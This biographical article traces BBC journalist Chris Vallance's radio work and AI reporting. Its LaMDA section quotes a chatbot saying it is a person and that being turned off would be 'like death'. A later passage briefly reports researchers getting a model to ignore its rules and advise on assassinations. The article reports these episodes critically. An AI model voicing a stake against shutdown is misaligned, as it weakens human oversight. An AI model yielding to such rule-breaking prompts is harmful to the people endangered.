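# Chris Vallance: BBC technology reporter and presenter

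## Early radio work with bloggers and listeners

Chris Vallance is a BBC journalist. In the 2000s he worked on radio programmes that drew their material from bloggers, podcasters and listeners. He later reported on technology for the BBC's news website, and as of 2026 he regularly presents *Tech Life*, the BBC World Service's weekly technology programme. No full biography of him appears to have been published, so this account of his career relies on what contemporaries wrote, posts and articles under his name, and programme credits.

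Radio 4 is the BBC's national speech station, and *PM* is its early-evening news programme. McNally reported in *Rajar* (2009) that the station had about 9.8 million listeners a week at the end of 2008. Radio 5 Live broadcasts news and sport round the clock, the World Service is the BBC's international broadcaster, and BBC News online is the BBC's written news site.

Articles on that site often carry a byline naming the reporter. The nearest equivalent in radio is the presenter credit in a programme's published notes, which leaves out the people who found the story, booked the guests and edited the tape. Vallance did a good deal of that work in the 2000s. His work in late 2007 and 2008 can be traced mainly because one of his programmes ran a blog with signed posts. Unofficial copies of the blog are still online.

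### Pods and Blogs

Pods and Blogs was a segment about bloggers and podcasters on *Up All Night*, 5 Live's overnight programme. In *The future of 5 Live* (2008), doctorvee counted it among the programme's regular features worth staying up for. Vallance, in *Our journey through pod history* (2006), dated *Up All Night*'s first report on podcasting to 11 October 2004, the same month that the person he described as Britain's first podcaster started. He wrote that "we" had reported on it, but this does not establish whether he was on the programme himself in 2004.

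Cybersoc's *my nancy white interview on bbc radio*, an undated blog post, gives the clearest statement of his role, calling him the segment's co-presenter. Pods and Blogs gave the blogger a minidisc recorder and a microphone and asked for an interview with Nancy White, a specialist in online communities. Vallance posted the running order on the day of the broadcast, and the interview went out at 3.20 on a Tuesday morning. A reader who had been unable to listen from Vietnam asked why a show about podcasts was not available as a podcast.

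Vallance had also interviewed another blogger, Russell Davies, about a book. Davies wrote in *radio radio* (2007) that it was the only interview about the book he enjoyed, because Vallance knew what a blog was. He had noticed the website of iPM, a new Radio 4 programme, and counted Vallance among its "good credentials". In another, undated post, Davies described Vallance as "doing both programmes", iPM and Pods and Blogs, and suspected this was no coincidence, since both let the audience see how radio gets made. Vallance's own posts also show him working on both. In January 2008 he put an interview with an American presidential candidate's internet campaign director on the iPM blog and pointed readers to a different edit of it at Pods and Blogs.

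### iPM, on and off the air

iPM grew out of *PM* and drew its stories from listeners and the web. It began in November 2007 as the last half hour of *PM* on a Saturday, with *PM*'s presenter, Eddie Mair, in the chair. Vallance (2007) was already posting on its blog on 31 October.

The first reviewer, Chisholm, was unimpressed. She wrote in *Hijacked by the people* (2007) that the opening edition led on immigration and Enoch Powell, a topic that Mair admitted his team had wanted to drop as old news. She heard nothing newsworthy in the discussion and grew tired of the constant plugs for the website. Mair seems to have tired of them too, as Chisholm reported that he told "his blogging counterpart, Chris Vallance" to shut up about the blog.

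After a few weeks iPM went off the air until April 2008. In the meantime Vallance reported for *PM* and kept the iPM blog going, and his posts there are the first sign of his work as a technology reporter. In *Archives for January 2008* (2008), he asked readers for leads from their own experience that could become news stories with some work, good blogs that few people knew, and stories that bloggers had covered but the rest of the media had missed. He also published "rough notes" on whatever he was working on, and his notes for 15 January included a question about how hard it was to delete a Facebook account. Three days later he had an interview with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, which was concerned that Facebook kept the data of people who only deactivated their profiles. He also published Facebook's reply and later added that the company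 had made full deletion easier.

At the end of January, Vallance asked readers whom he should speak to about botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked to send spam or attack websites. By 18 February he had a piece for *PM*, and he posted the longer interviews behind it, with a security researcher, an FBI official and a Metropolitan Police detective, in *Archives for February 2008* (2008). That month, as conspiracy theories spread about broken undersea internet cables, he found an analyst who thought that reports of a fifth break came from a misunderstanding, and he put "probably false" in the headline. He also told readers that an editor had decided not to run his piece on the file-sharing site Pirate Bay.

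### How a listener's idea became a story

By the autumn iPM was back, now at 5.45 on Saturday mornings and as a podcast, and Vallance gave a talk about it called "Radio Beyond the Phone-in". The source for the talk is *Web 2.0*, Charman-Anderson's notes, which went online on 2 October 2008. The notes omit words and switch between "we" and "they", so the ideas are probably Vallance's but the phrasing may not be.

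The argument was that Radio 4 listeners know a lot, so a programme should try to use what they know. The web could also bring in the many experts who never listen. There was a competitive reason too, because mainstream newsrooms all follow much the same agenda and outsiders might have stories that nobody else had reported.

The team posted stories on the blog before they were finished. Sometimes they asked for a particular kind of help, and sometimes they only described what interested them and waited to see who responded. On 16 October Vallance posted a picture of the coming Saturday's running order from the BBC's newsroom computer system and invited opening lines and questions for the guests. He held back only the embargoed figures for the lead item.

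Ordinary reporting followed. According to Charman-Anderson, the blog was only a way of listening and getting ideas, not a replacement for traditional journalism. In one example from the talk, Iraqis were saying that Sunni militias had begun to turn on al-Qaeda. iPM interviewed an Iraqi dentist who blogged about it, then spoke to a spokesman for the US forces and to a journalist. Vallance had returned to the subject in January with a Baghdad blogger, apparently the same man, whose neighbourhood had since become much more dangerous. The blogger wondered whether the violence was simply moving into areas that had been safe.

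In November 2008, one story went from listeners' emails to a radio piece in about a week. Two listeners, a further-education teacher and a former housemaster at a boys' school, wrote in about students who were falling behind because of computer games. Vallance posted the emails on the blog with an interview with John Charlton, a psychologist at the University of Bolton, who had studied 430 players of one online game and classed between 10 and 15 per cent of them as addicted (Vallance and Tracey, *Archives for November 2008*, 2008). Among the dozens of comments that followed, one player said he had spent 16- to 18-hour days on a game and damaged his first year at university. A single mother who could not go out in the evenings said the game had given her a social life. Vallance added both comments to the post, and by the next day he had produced a piece for *PM* featuring fans queuing for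 the new *World of Warcraft* and a player who had just given it up.

The last step was to share the story before the programme aired. A teacher rang iPM because AQA, an English exam board, had dropped a Carol Ann Duffy poem about a psychopath and knife crime after an invigilator complained. The team blogged about it and told BBC News online, and the Press Association and then the newspapers picked it up. By Saturday *The Guardian* had a new poem from Duffy attacking the invigilator, and iPM had to change its programme. Vallance thought sharing the story was worth the disruption.

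His other example was an interview with Sir Clive Sinclair, the home-computer pioneer, who said in passing that flying cars had always fascinated him. The newspapers focused on the cars, as did BBC News online. The first version of its article, *Sinclair dreams of 'flying cars'*, credited the interview to *PM*, and a version about a day later corrected that to *iPM*. Vallance offered the recording, more or less uncut, to Boing Boing, a technology and culture blog whose readers had grown up with Sinclair's machines. The blog published his message and a link in *Sir Clive Sinclair, UK home computer market pioneer (audio)* (2008).

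### The credit-crunch map

iPM's largest experiment in gathering information from the public was a map. In April 2008, as banks cut back their lending and household bills rose, the programme asked people which single factor was hurting them most. It worked with the Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis at University College London, whose website MapTube drew the results. Vallance had blogged from one of the centre's conferences that February and interviewed a researcher there, which may be where the connection came from.

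Jennifer Tracey, who worked on iPM with Vallance, explained the rules in *Mapping the credit crunch* (2008). Participants chose one of six answers and typed the first part of their postcode, and the site redrew the map every half hour. Each area took the colour of its most popular answer, so if 800 people chose mortgages and 799 chose food, the map showed mortgages. This made the map easy to read but a poor measurement, and the participants had also selected themselves. Tracey called the exercise "totally unscientific" from the start.

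About 22,000 people took part, according to notes of the talk. This seems to conflict with a post by Vallance in Tracey and Mair's *Archives for October 2008* (2008), which gives 22,000 as the number of people who named the cost of filling up the car as their biggest worry. But in the talk, Vallance described fuel as the main concern outside London and housing and food prices as the main concerns inside it, so 22,000 was probably the total number of participants and the post was loosely worded.

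The exercise revealed a regional contrast, and the programme repeated it that October with new categories, including job security. But the biggest story on the subject came from a listener, who emailed to point out that heating oil had gone up far more than petrol. According to Charman-Anderson, this was what really connected with the audience.

### The tip about communications data

The example that Vallance seems to have valued most began with an iPM discussion of mobile-phone location data and apps that track people. A man then got in touch about changes he had learned of to the way the police could monitor communications data, meaning the record of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. iPM reported the story in July 2008. A few days later Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, gave an interview to Radio 4's lunchtime news programme, *The World at One*. Statewatch's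 *UK* quotes his warning that a government database of everyone's phone and internet communications would be "a step too far for the British way of life", and newspapers took up the warning.

In the talk, Vallance concluded that a listener's suggestion had helped to form the wider news agenda. "Helped" seems fair, but a stronger claim would be hard to support. The order of events is reasonably certain, because Vallance gave the same order on the blog in October. But Thomas's press release, as Statewatch quotes it, commented on "speculation" about the government's plans and did not mention iPM, and the BBC's *Warning over phone calls database* described the plans as a rumour about a forthcoming bill. Thomas could have heard that rumour from several sources.

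Later news supported the tip. On 15 October 2008 Vallance noted the coverage of a speech by the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith. Her department confirmed that it was considering a database of the numbers people dialled, the websites they visited and the addresses they emailed, but Smith ruled out one that would hold the content of their messages. Vallance wrote that this was in line with what iPM had reported in July.

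Listeners also sent more modest tips. When a list of members of the far-right British National Party leaked that November, a listener emailed iPM just after five in the afternoon, and the team passed the link to colleagues at Westminster. Vallance thanked the listener on the blog and acknowledged that the story had already broken online. The same month, a listener noticed that the winning idea in a government competition for new public information websites, which *PM* had announced, closely resembled an existing site. The Cabinet Office admitted the oversight.

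### The limits Vallance named

Vallance told his audience that it would be easy to be tokenistic. The iPM team wanted to avoid asking people what they thought without having a purpose for the answers. Chisholm's complaint about the first edition was similar, and the later cases are a fairly good response to it, because in each a listener supplied a fact or an experience that the programme could follow up.

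The second limit was volume. Charman-Anderson recorded it as "the 133m blog question" of how a small team could monitor that many blogs. iPM had built a filter with Yahoo Pipes, a tool for combining and sorting web feeds, but the filter was very complex and still left a great deal to read. Vallance offered no solution. He also conceded that any news programme could work with people online in this way, and that more were starting to. The case for a dedicated programme was that it could build a community and some expertise.

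The notes do not mention another difficulty, which Vallance had written about in February. Reporters were taking photographs and quotations from the social network profiles of young people who had died in Bridgend, in south Wales. The local MP had received complaints, which she could not substantiate, that some reporters had posed as online friends to get this material. Vallance interviewed the director of the Press Complaints Commission, then the newspapers' self-regulatory body, about where the boundaries lay. Vallance himself thought the web was a wonderful tool for journalists and that they had to use it ethically.

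### From 2009 to 2021

Vallance's last dated post found on the iPM blog is from 29 November 2008, and it asks listeners for ideas for the following week. By March 2009 Jamillah Knowles was presenting Pods and Blogs, which had also become a podcast. Lawson, in *Interview with me on BBC Radio 5 Live* (2009), praised her work on it and did not mention Vallance. It is unclear when he left the segment, or whether he had left it altogether by then.

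No dated source naming him between 2009 and 2021 has been found, though one may exist. media.info's directory page *BBC Radio 4* lists him as a producer at the station, but the entry is undated, and the list still includes the broadcaster Anthony Clare, who died in 2007.

In July 2015 the security company NCC Group showed *PM* part of a technique for attacking cars through digital radio. A car's entertainment system processes the text and pictures that arrive with a broadcast, so an attacker with a cheap transmitter could send it malicious code and might then gain control of the brakes or steering. The BBC's *Car hack uses digital-radio broadcasts to seize control* may be Vallance's work, but it has no byline, and so far only the programme and the subject connect him with it. The next report that is clearly his is a 2022 BBC News article about LaMDA, a Google language model, which carries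 his byline.

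## Online reporting on AI and its risks

Vallance's earliest report on AI with a confirmed byline is about a dispute over whether one of Google's language models might have feelings. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI division, was arguing publicly in June 2022 that it might. Google had built the model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), to hold free-flowing conversations. ChatGPT was released five months later, and few people outside the industry had yet talked to a system like this.

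The online copy of the BBC's *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings* names no reporter, but an Indonesian translation confirms Vallance's byline and credits him as a technology journalist. The translation is better evidence for the byline than for the wording, because it differs from the English in places. It gives the title of Lemoine's transcript as "Is Lamda alive?" instead of "Is Lamda sentient?" and describes Lemoine as one of LaMDA's creators, which the English version does not.

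### The LaMDA report

As evidence, Lemoine published a conversation that he and a collaborator had with LaMDA. He told the system he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA's reply was "Absolutely", followed by a wish for everyone to understand that it was a person. When the collaborator asked about the nature of its consciousness, the answer was that it was aware of its existence, wanted to learn more about the world and sometimes felt happy or sad. The conversation later included a passage about a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death for me".

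In a separate blog post, Lemoine wrote that he wanted Google to treat LaMDA as an employee and to seek its consent before using it in experiments. He was on paid leave by the time Vallance's article appeared.

Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, told the BBC in a statement that nothing supported Lemoine's belief, that there was "lots of evidence against it", and that Lemoine had already been told this. He explained the transcript by saying that systems of this kind imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences, so they can improvise on any subject. If asked what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur, for example, they can generate text about melting and roaring. He said LaMDA in particular tended to go along with leading questions and with whatever pattern the user had set.

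That last point is the strongest argument in the article because readers can check it against the transcript, where Lemoine's question already contained the answer he got. Vallance printed both the question and Gabriel's explanation, several paragraphs apart, and left readers to connect them. But the argument shows only that a system could produce these sentences without feeling anything, not that LaMDA felt nothing. Gabriel also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who made such sweeping claims. This argument is weaker because it concerns only what Google's staff had said, in which the company had an obvious interest.

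The outside critics focused more on Lemoine than on LaMDA. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University compared him to the dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that people are "predisposed to anthropomorphise even with only the shallowest of signals", and that Google's engineers are no exception. She gave the example of Eliza, which Vallance explained was a very simple early program. Popular versions of it turned a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. Both critics gave a reason to distrust Lemoine's impression, but neither proposed a way to test whether he was right. Their comments came from Twitter, where Vallance could find expert opinion much as iPM had found it on blogs.

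Vallance also reported that "some ethicists", whom he did not name, argued that if a machine could persuade an expert like Lemoine that it had a mind, companies should tell users when they are talking to a machine. This is the only policy proposal in the article that does not depend on LaMDA having feelings.

The article's headline and first sentence attribute the claim to the engineer, and Google's rejection appears in the fourth paragraph, before any of the transcript. The article ends with Lemoine, who said that rather than thinking in scientific terms he had listened to LaMDA "as it spoke from the heart", and that he hoped others who read its words would hear the same thing. This ending is sympathetic to him, though in the quotation he also concedes much of the case against him.

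### Five more bylines

For the following year and a half, the best evidence comes from an academic study of the BBC's coverage of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News* (Lao and You, 2024) analyses 78 articles and lists them with their authors in an appendix. Vallance's name is on five of them, all from the technology section.

| Date | Headline | Byline |
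|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2023 | AI risks destabilising world, deputy PM to tell UN | Vallance |
| 10 October 2023 | Warning AI industry could use as much energy as the Netherlands | Zoe Kleinman and Vallance |
| 25 October 2023 | AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns | Vallance |
| 1 November 2023 | What is AI, how does it work and what can it be used for? | Shiona McCallum, Vallance and Jennifer Clarke |
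| 3 January 2024 | Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank | Vallance and Imran Rahman-Jones |

Vallance wrote at least five articles on the subject, since the list covers only those in the sample. Kleinman's name appears on 13 of the 78 articles, which suggests that Vallance was one of several reporters on the subject and not the main one. Four of his five articles came out in the six weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safe use of AI. The explainer is dated 1 November, the day the summit opened.

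Apart from the explainer, these headlines are all warnings, about international stability, energy use, cyber-attacks and terrorism law. They show what Vallance was covering but are poor evidence of his own views on AI. Three of the four attribute the warning to a minister, a report or a think tank, and the fourth labels its claim as a warning. A reporter also does not have the final say over what gets published. In 2008, for example, an editor turned down Vallance's piece on Pirate Bay.

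The BBC has repeatedly rewritten the explainer, and a public record of edits lists 13 changes. A later version is titled *What is AI, and how do programmes like ChatGPT and DeepSeek work?* (DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company). The BBC also changed the opening, which had described AI as "developing at high speed", to say that AI has become part of everyday life over the past decade. The 2023 byline therefore doesn't show who wrote any particular sentence in the later text.

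### Whose opinion is it?

On the iPM blog, Vallance wrote in the first person and sometimes gave his own opinion, for instance that journalists had to use the web ethically. He does neither in the LaMDA report, where he attributes nearly every judgement to other people, either by quoting them or by summarising the views of a named person or group.

Vallance compared LaMDA's passage about being turned off to Hal, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. After quoting the line about death, he attributed it to "the Google computer system", which reminds readers that the speaker is a machine. He put LaMDA's "wants" in quotation marks and described anthropomorphising as projecting human feelings on to words that come from code and large databases of language. These choices lean towards the sceptics, but a careful reporter would write the same way about an extraordinary claim with thin evidence,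 so they do not amount to an opinion on machine consciousness. No statement by Vallance has turned up on that question or on whether AI threatens humanity.

### The extinction statement

The available evidence does not establish that Vallance wrote the BBC's main report on existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. The online copy of that report, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, from May 2023, has no byline. The report is also missing from the list that Lao and You compiled, but this is weak evidence because the list has a gap from late April to mid-September 2023. The article does show how BBC News covered the subject between Vallance's report on LaMDA and his articles in autumn 2023.

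Vallance was reporting on a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, had published on its website. The statement was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dozens of people had backed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had also backed it. They and a third researcher shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for the work behind modern AI.

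The BBC listed four possible disasters from the Center's website. In the first, people use AI as a weapon, for example by building chemical weapons with drug-discovery tools. In the second, AI-generated misinformation destabilises society and weakens its ability to make decisions together. In the third, fewer and fewer people control AI, and regimes use it for surveillance and censorship. The last is enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI as they do in the film *Wall-E*.

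Only the weapons scenario leads at all directly to mass death. The others describe the loss of shared judgement, freedom or competence. Those losses could be permanent, which would make them existential risks in the broader sense, but the article does not explain how any of them would lead to extinction, the most important step in the argument behind its headline.

Yann LeCun, the third joint winner of the Turing Award, who then also worked at Meta, had tweeted that the most common reaction among AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". In the quoted passage, he reported his colleagues' opinions without giving a reason to think they were right. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued to the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise, and that talking about them drew attention away from near-term harms.

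Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, described some of those harms to BBC News. She expected AI to spread biased or unfair automated decisions that nobody could inspect or contest, and to increase misinformation to the point of "fracturing reality". Many AI tools are trained on text, art and music that people made, and she thought the tools' creators had in effect moved much wealth and power from the public to a few private companies. Her concerns about misinformation and concentrated power overlap with the Center's scenarios, so the two camps were closer than the article's division between them suggests.

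Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also told BBC News that people should not set present concerns against future risks, since work on present problems could help with later ones. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about distraction, although it assumes there is enough attention and money for both. It does not address Narayanan's other objection, that the disasters were unrealistic.

Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, began by citing AI's benefits, saying it had recently helped paralysed people to walk and discovered new antibiotics. He said the task was to make sure this happened safely. He had met the chief executives of major AI companies the week before to discuss "guardrails" and regulation, had raised the subject with other G7 leaders, and would raise it again in the United States. He wanted people concerned about existential risk to be "reassured that the government is looking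 very carefully at this", but he did not commit to any particular rule. The most concrete regulatory idea in the article was OpenAI's suggestion that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The article has the same structure as the LaMDA report, with an attributed claim first, a warning in the fourth paragraph that others disagree, and then the details. This structure is common in news writing, so it does not indicate who wrote the article. The unnamed reporter had some independence from the campaign's publicity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* included a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer, a comparison with the scientists who built the atomic bomb, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The BBC used none of these. It also kept some distance in its wording, calling the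 existential threat "supposed" and saying that coverage of it had "snowballed" since March.

### The debate since 2023

The 2023 statement gave no probability. By September 2026, researchers' estimates had reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far more. Axios also asked why anyone was racing to build something that its own makers thought could destroy us, a question the BBC had not put to the company heads who signed the statement.

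*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some individual estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements about different periods under different assumptions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They suggest that some insiders take the risk seriously, but they come from people who chose to give a number in public and so can't be used to infer what most researchers think.

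Narayanan's point about capability is now the most dated, because it concerned the systems of 2023. In October 2026 *Le Monde* ran a headline about OpenAI's latest mathematical results that quoted the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research". As *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions, such results alone do not show that general intelligence has begun to speed up its own development. Narayanan's concern about distraction never depended on how capable AI was.

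### Reports without a confirmed byline

A 2023 BBC report on AI and jobs has the same problem as the extinction article. The Ghanaian radio station Class FM reprinted it as *AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs* and credited only the BBC. The figure came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which estimated that AI could do a quarter of the work tasks in the United States and Europe and eventually raise the annual value of goods and services worldwide by 7 per cent. The bank put the share of tasks at 46 per cent in administrative work and 44 per cent in legal work, but 6 per cent in construction and 4 per cent in maintenance.

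Vallance sought out doubts for this report too. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Martin School said there was no way of knowing how many jobs generative AI would replace, but he expected it to lower wages. After satellite navigation and Uber made knowledge of London's streets less valuable, existing drivers' earnings fell by around 10 per cent, according to his research, but the number of drivers did not fall. He thought journalists' earnings could fall too, as ChatGPT let more people with average writing skills produce articles. Torsten Bell, then head of the Resolution Foundation think tank, advised taking all firm predictions with "a very large pinch of salt".

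Vallance's byline is also unconfirmed for the BBC's coverage of the March 2023 open letter, in which Elon Musk and others urged a halt to development of the next generation of AI, and of Willow, Google's quantum-computing chip. He may have written any of these articles. His last confirmed byline on an AI article is the one on terrorism law from January 2024, and none from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

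## Presenting Tech Life on the World Service

Vallance's earliest confirmed credit as a presenter of *Tech Life* is for an episode that the programme's BBC archive dates to 9 April 2024. The episode was mainly about space junk. It also covered internet outages, the world's largest digital camera, and a video game that a doctor in Argentina had created to calm children before an operation.

*Tech Life* is a weekly magazine programme of about 26 and a half minutes. It usually has three or four unrelated items, some of them interviews and others reports from around the world. The BBC promises that the programme will hold technology giants to account and "ask who wins, and who loses, in the technology transformation". Listeners can send in questions and stories by email or WhatsApp.

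The BBC usually names the presenter and producer at the end of each episode's notes. Podcast directories reproduce these notes, and a second directory has the same BBC credit for 9 April.

### From Tech Tent to Tech Life

The programme was previously called *Tech Tent*. The Computer History Museum's undated profile *Rory Cellan-Jones* names Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, as its presenter. He was still presenting most editions in July 2021, when Vallance joined him as one of two "BBC tech reporters" to discuss Covid-19 apps, ransomware and new American laws on repairing devices. That appearance is the first dated evidence of Vallance's work in more than twelve years. He appeared again in August, when Zoe Kleinman presented an edition on fears that the Taliban could use biometric databases to target Afghans, and in November, in an edition on arrests of alleged ransomware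 hackers.

Over the next two years or so, he contributed reports while other people presented. Two were about social media moderators. In June 2022, a Facebook moderator told him about the strain of viewing graphic content from the war in Ukraine. In April 2023, Trevin Brownee, a former Facebook moderator in Kenya, told him he had lost his "human side" because of the work. Vallance also explained a former Twitter employee's allegations of lax security at the company, and met a team that hoped to rebuild Ukrainian schools with 3D printing.

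He also covered AI in this work. In August 2023 he reported on a watermark Google DeepMind had developed to show whether an image was machine-generated. In January 2024 he examined voice cloning and spoke to an AI by telephone. The programme and the BBC's website sometimes covered the same story on the same day. On 10 October 2023, the date of Vallance and Kleinman's article on AI's energy use, *Tech Life* led with the same comparison to the Netherlands, although the BBC's notes do not name the presenter or the reporter.

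The BBC was still using the name *Tech Tent* on 6 January 2023 and had switched to *Tech Life* by 11 April. Between those dates, the World Service ended another technology programme, *Digital Planet*, on Tuesday 28 March. *Tech Life* moved from its usual Friday to the next Tuesday and stayed on that day, so it probably took over the slot. In May, the old programme's podcast feed carried a 34-second message directing listeners to *Tech Life*.

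Vallance may have presented Tech Life before April 2024. The BBC left the presenter's name out of most of its notes from late 2021 until March 2024, so any earlier appearance as presenter could easily have gone unrecorded.

### Sharing the programme

Vallance has always shared the presenting with others. The other regular presenter is Shiona McCallum, who shared the byline on the BBC's AI explainer with him. The table shows the number of credits for each presenter in three unbroken runs of weekly episodes.

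| Period | Episodes | Vallance | McCallum | Other presenters | No presenter credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April to 19 November 2024 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| 21 October 2025 to 7 April 2026 | 25 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 September to 24 November 2026 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In 2024 the presenters of Tech Life were Vallance, McCallum, Kleinman, Alasdair Keane and Graham Fraser. Vallance presented the most episodes, though his share is slightly overstated because the count starts with his own first credit. By the winter of 2025 Vallance and McCallum were the regular presenters, often on alternate weeks. The only other presenter that winter was Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, who shared one of Vallance's episodes.

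The remaining credit in the BBC's notes for autumn 2026 is for Imran Rahman-Jones, who presented and produced a special about the UK's national supercomputer. Vallance's share of the credits rises with each period, but eleven episodes are too few to show that he has become the main presenter. If McCallum had presented one of Vallance's episodes, they would have had five each. The counts also leave out most of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

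### What a presenter does not do

The presenter of a *Tech Life* episode may not have chosen its subjects or carried out every interview. In November 2025, for example, Vallance presented an episode about a prize that King Charles had given to seven pioneers of AI. Kleinman interviewed two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, according to the BBC's notes on the programme. She had been at the ceremony in St James's Palace.

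The notes for autumn 2026 name Vallance as the interviewer only once, for the interview with Gina Neff on 24 November. In the same episode, Laura Cress interviewed game designers and McCallum reported on a police chatbot. For most other items the BBC used "we" or "Tech Life", which could mean Vallance, a producer or another reporter.

He may also have worked on episodes that he did not present. One directory's copy of the BBC's *Tech Life* notes lists McCallum as presenter and Vallance as producer of the 10 March 2026 episode, which included an item on scientists using AI in their research. Production work would fit with his years at iPM. But this is his only producer credit in any of these runs, and directories list different producers for the episode, so the credit may be a mistake.

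### AI in the autumn 2026 episodes

AI came up in five of the six episodes Vallance presented that autumn and was the lead item in three. On 22 September the programme covered how far China had come in developing AI and what was holding it back, with an expert explaining the thinking in Beijing. The programme had already covered Chinese AI in January, when McCallum presented an item on its growing use by American companies.

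A week later, security researchers discussed how they had got an AI model to ignore its rules and advise on assassinations and terrorist attacks. This was the autumn item closest to Vallance's articles on cyber-attacks and terrorism law, though the researchers were describing their own result rather than warning about the future.

On 13 October a Facebook whistleblower whose story had inspired a new film talked about social media and AI. The programme two weeks later included an interview with a comedian whose jokes an AI avatar had retold to millions of people without permission. On 24 November game designers made a similar complaint, saying that someone had used AI to copy their game before its release. Listeners can judge cases like these more easily than a forecast because they can compare the copy with the original. The cases also involve harm to particular people, which some critics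 of the 2023 extinction statement wanted to receive more attention.

Vallance interviewed Neff, who was on the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which experts report on the technology's progress every five years. Five years is a long interval in this field. ChatGPT was only four years old at the time of the interview, so its whole history would fit between two reports. But the interval also gives a panel time to see which predictions came true, which a weekly programme can rarely do. The BBC's notes do not include Vallance's questions or Neff's answers. Neff had been on the programme before, discussing on *Tech Tent* in July 2022 how individuals and technology companies should respond to abortion becoming illegal in parts of the United States.

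Vallance's six episodes had 19 items, and the descriptions of seven, a little over a third, mention AI. An item about fifty thousand autonomous machines would make it eight if robotics is counted as AI. In McCallum's four episodes, four of the 12 items involved AI. AI was a regular subject with both presenters, and the shares are too close to suggest that Vallance was the programme's AI specialist.

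### Earlier episodes about AI

Vallance and Tidy presented a special edition about robots on 13 January 2026, though only Tidy met the robots. Companies had recently revealed a series of humanoid robots, and many people in Silicon Valley thought these would be the next big leap in AI. The programme was about whether people would let them into their homes within a few years. Many of the robots still struggled to pick up a glass or water a plant, tasks that a household robot would have to do reliably in rooms not designed for it.

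The episode of 31 March included a secondary item on whether the AI boom was also causing a boom in electronic waste. It followed a report by Yasmin Morgan-Griffiths on the science that could help communities take polluters to court. The item extended the environmental question in the 2023 energy article from AI's electricity use to its discarded equipment. The link between AI and waste appears in the notes only as a question, so they don't show that the programme found one.

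Other episodes under Vallance's name dealt with AI at work. In 2024 the programme looked at whether AI would replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and spoke to two voice-over artists in New York who were suing a company they said had stolen their voices. Items in October 2025 covered fashion models' fears about AI and how AI companies' data-collecting bots were affecting Wikipedia. More hopeful coverage included a 2024 episode that led with a tool that helps doctors find signs of lung cancer on chest scans, and another that included AI's part in the discovery of an antibiotic.

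Several episodes were about whether people can trust what a machine tells them. For *Is this show fake?*, in November 2024, the team used a new Google tool to generate an imitation podcast and then interviewed the head of the tool, Steven Johnson. According to the episode notes, humans still made the real programme. In December 2025 Vallance presented an item on a study that had found chatbots could persuade people with false facts, and what this could mean for politics. An episode in February 2026 included Nvidia on making chatbots sound more human, and an item on how people form and break emotional connections with AI. Lemoine's belief that LaMDA had spoken "from the heart" was an early example of the problem of trusting what a machine says.

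The item nearest to existential risk aired on 21 October 2025, in an episode presented by McCallum rather than Vallance. It was an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was backing a call from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations for international agreement on "red lines" that AI must never cross, to prevent risks to humanity. The notes for the 29 episodes credited to Vallance in the table don't mention extinction, but it may still have come up on air, because the notes give each item only a sentence or two.

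### Fridges, floppy disks and PHP

Most of what Vallance presented in autumn 2026 had no stated connection with AI. Judging by the BBC's notes, the season's largest technology story was the discovery of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. A week before the episode of 27 October, few people outside the industry had heard of it. The episode, titled *The man who 'saved the internet'*, told the story through insiders. The title apparently refers to Ondřej Surý, whose photograph accompanied the notes.

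The 10 November episode led with the security of everyday devices, after a wave of cyber-attacks on commercial fridges in Europe. It also covered how the American midterm elections affected technology around the world. Other items that autumn were about an entrepreneur's plan to build a data centre from the spare computing power of satellites, rotating sails that might cut pollution from container ships, and a game developer who had spent ten years inventing his own programming language.

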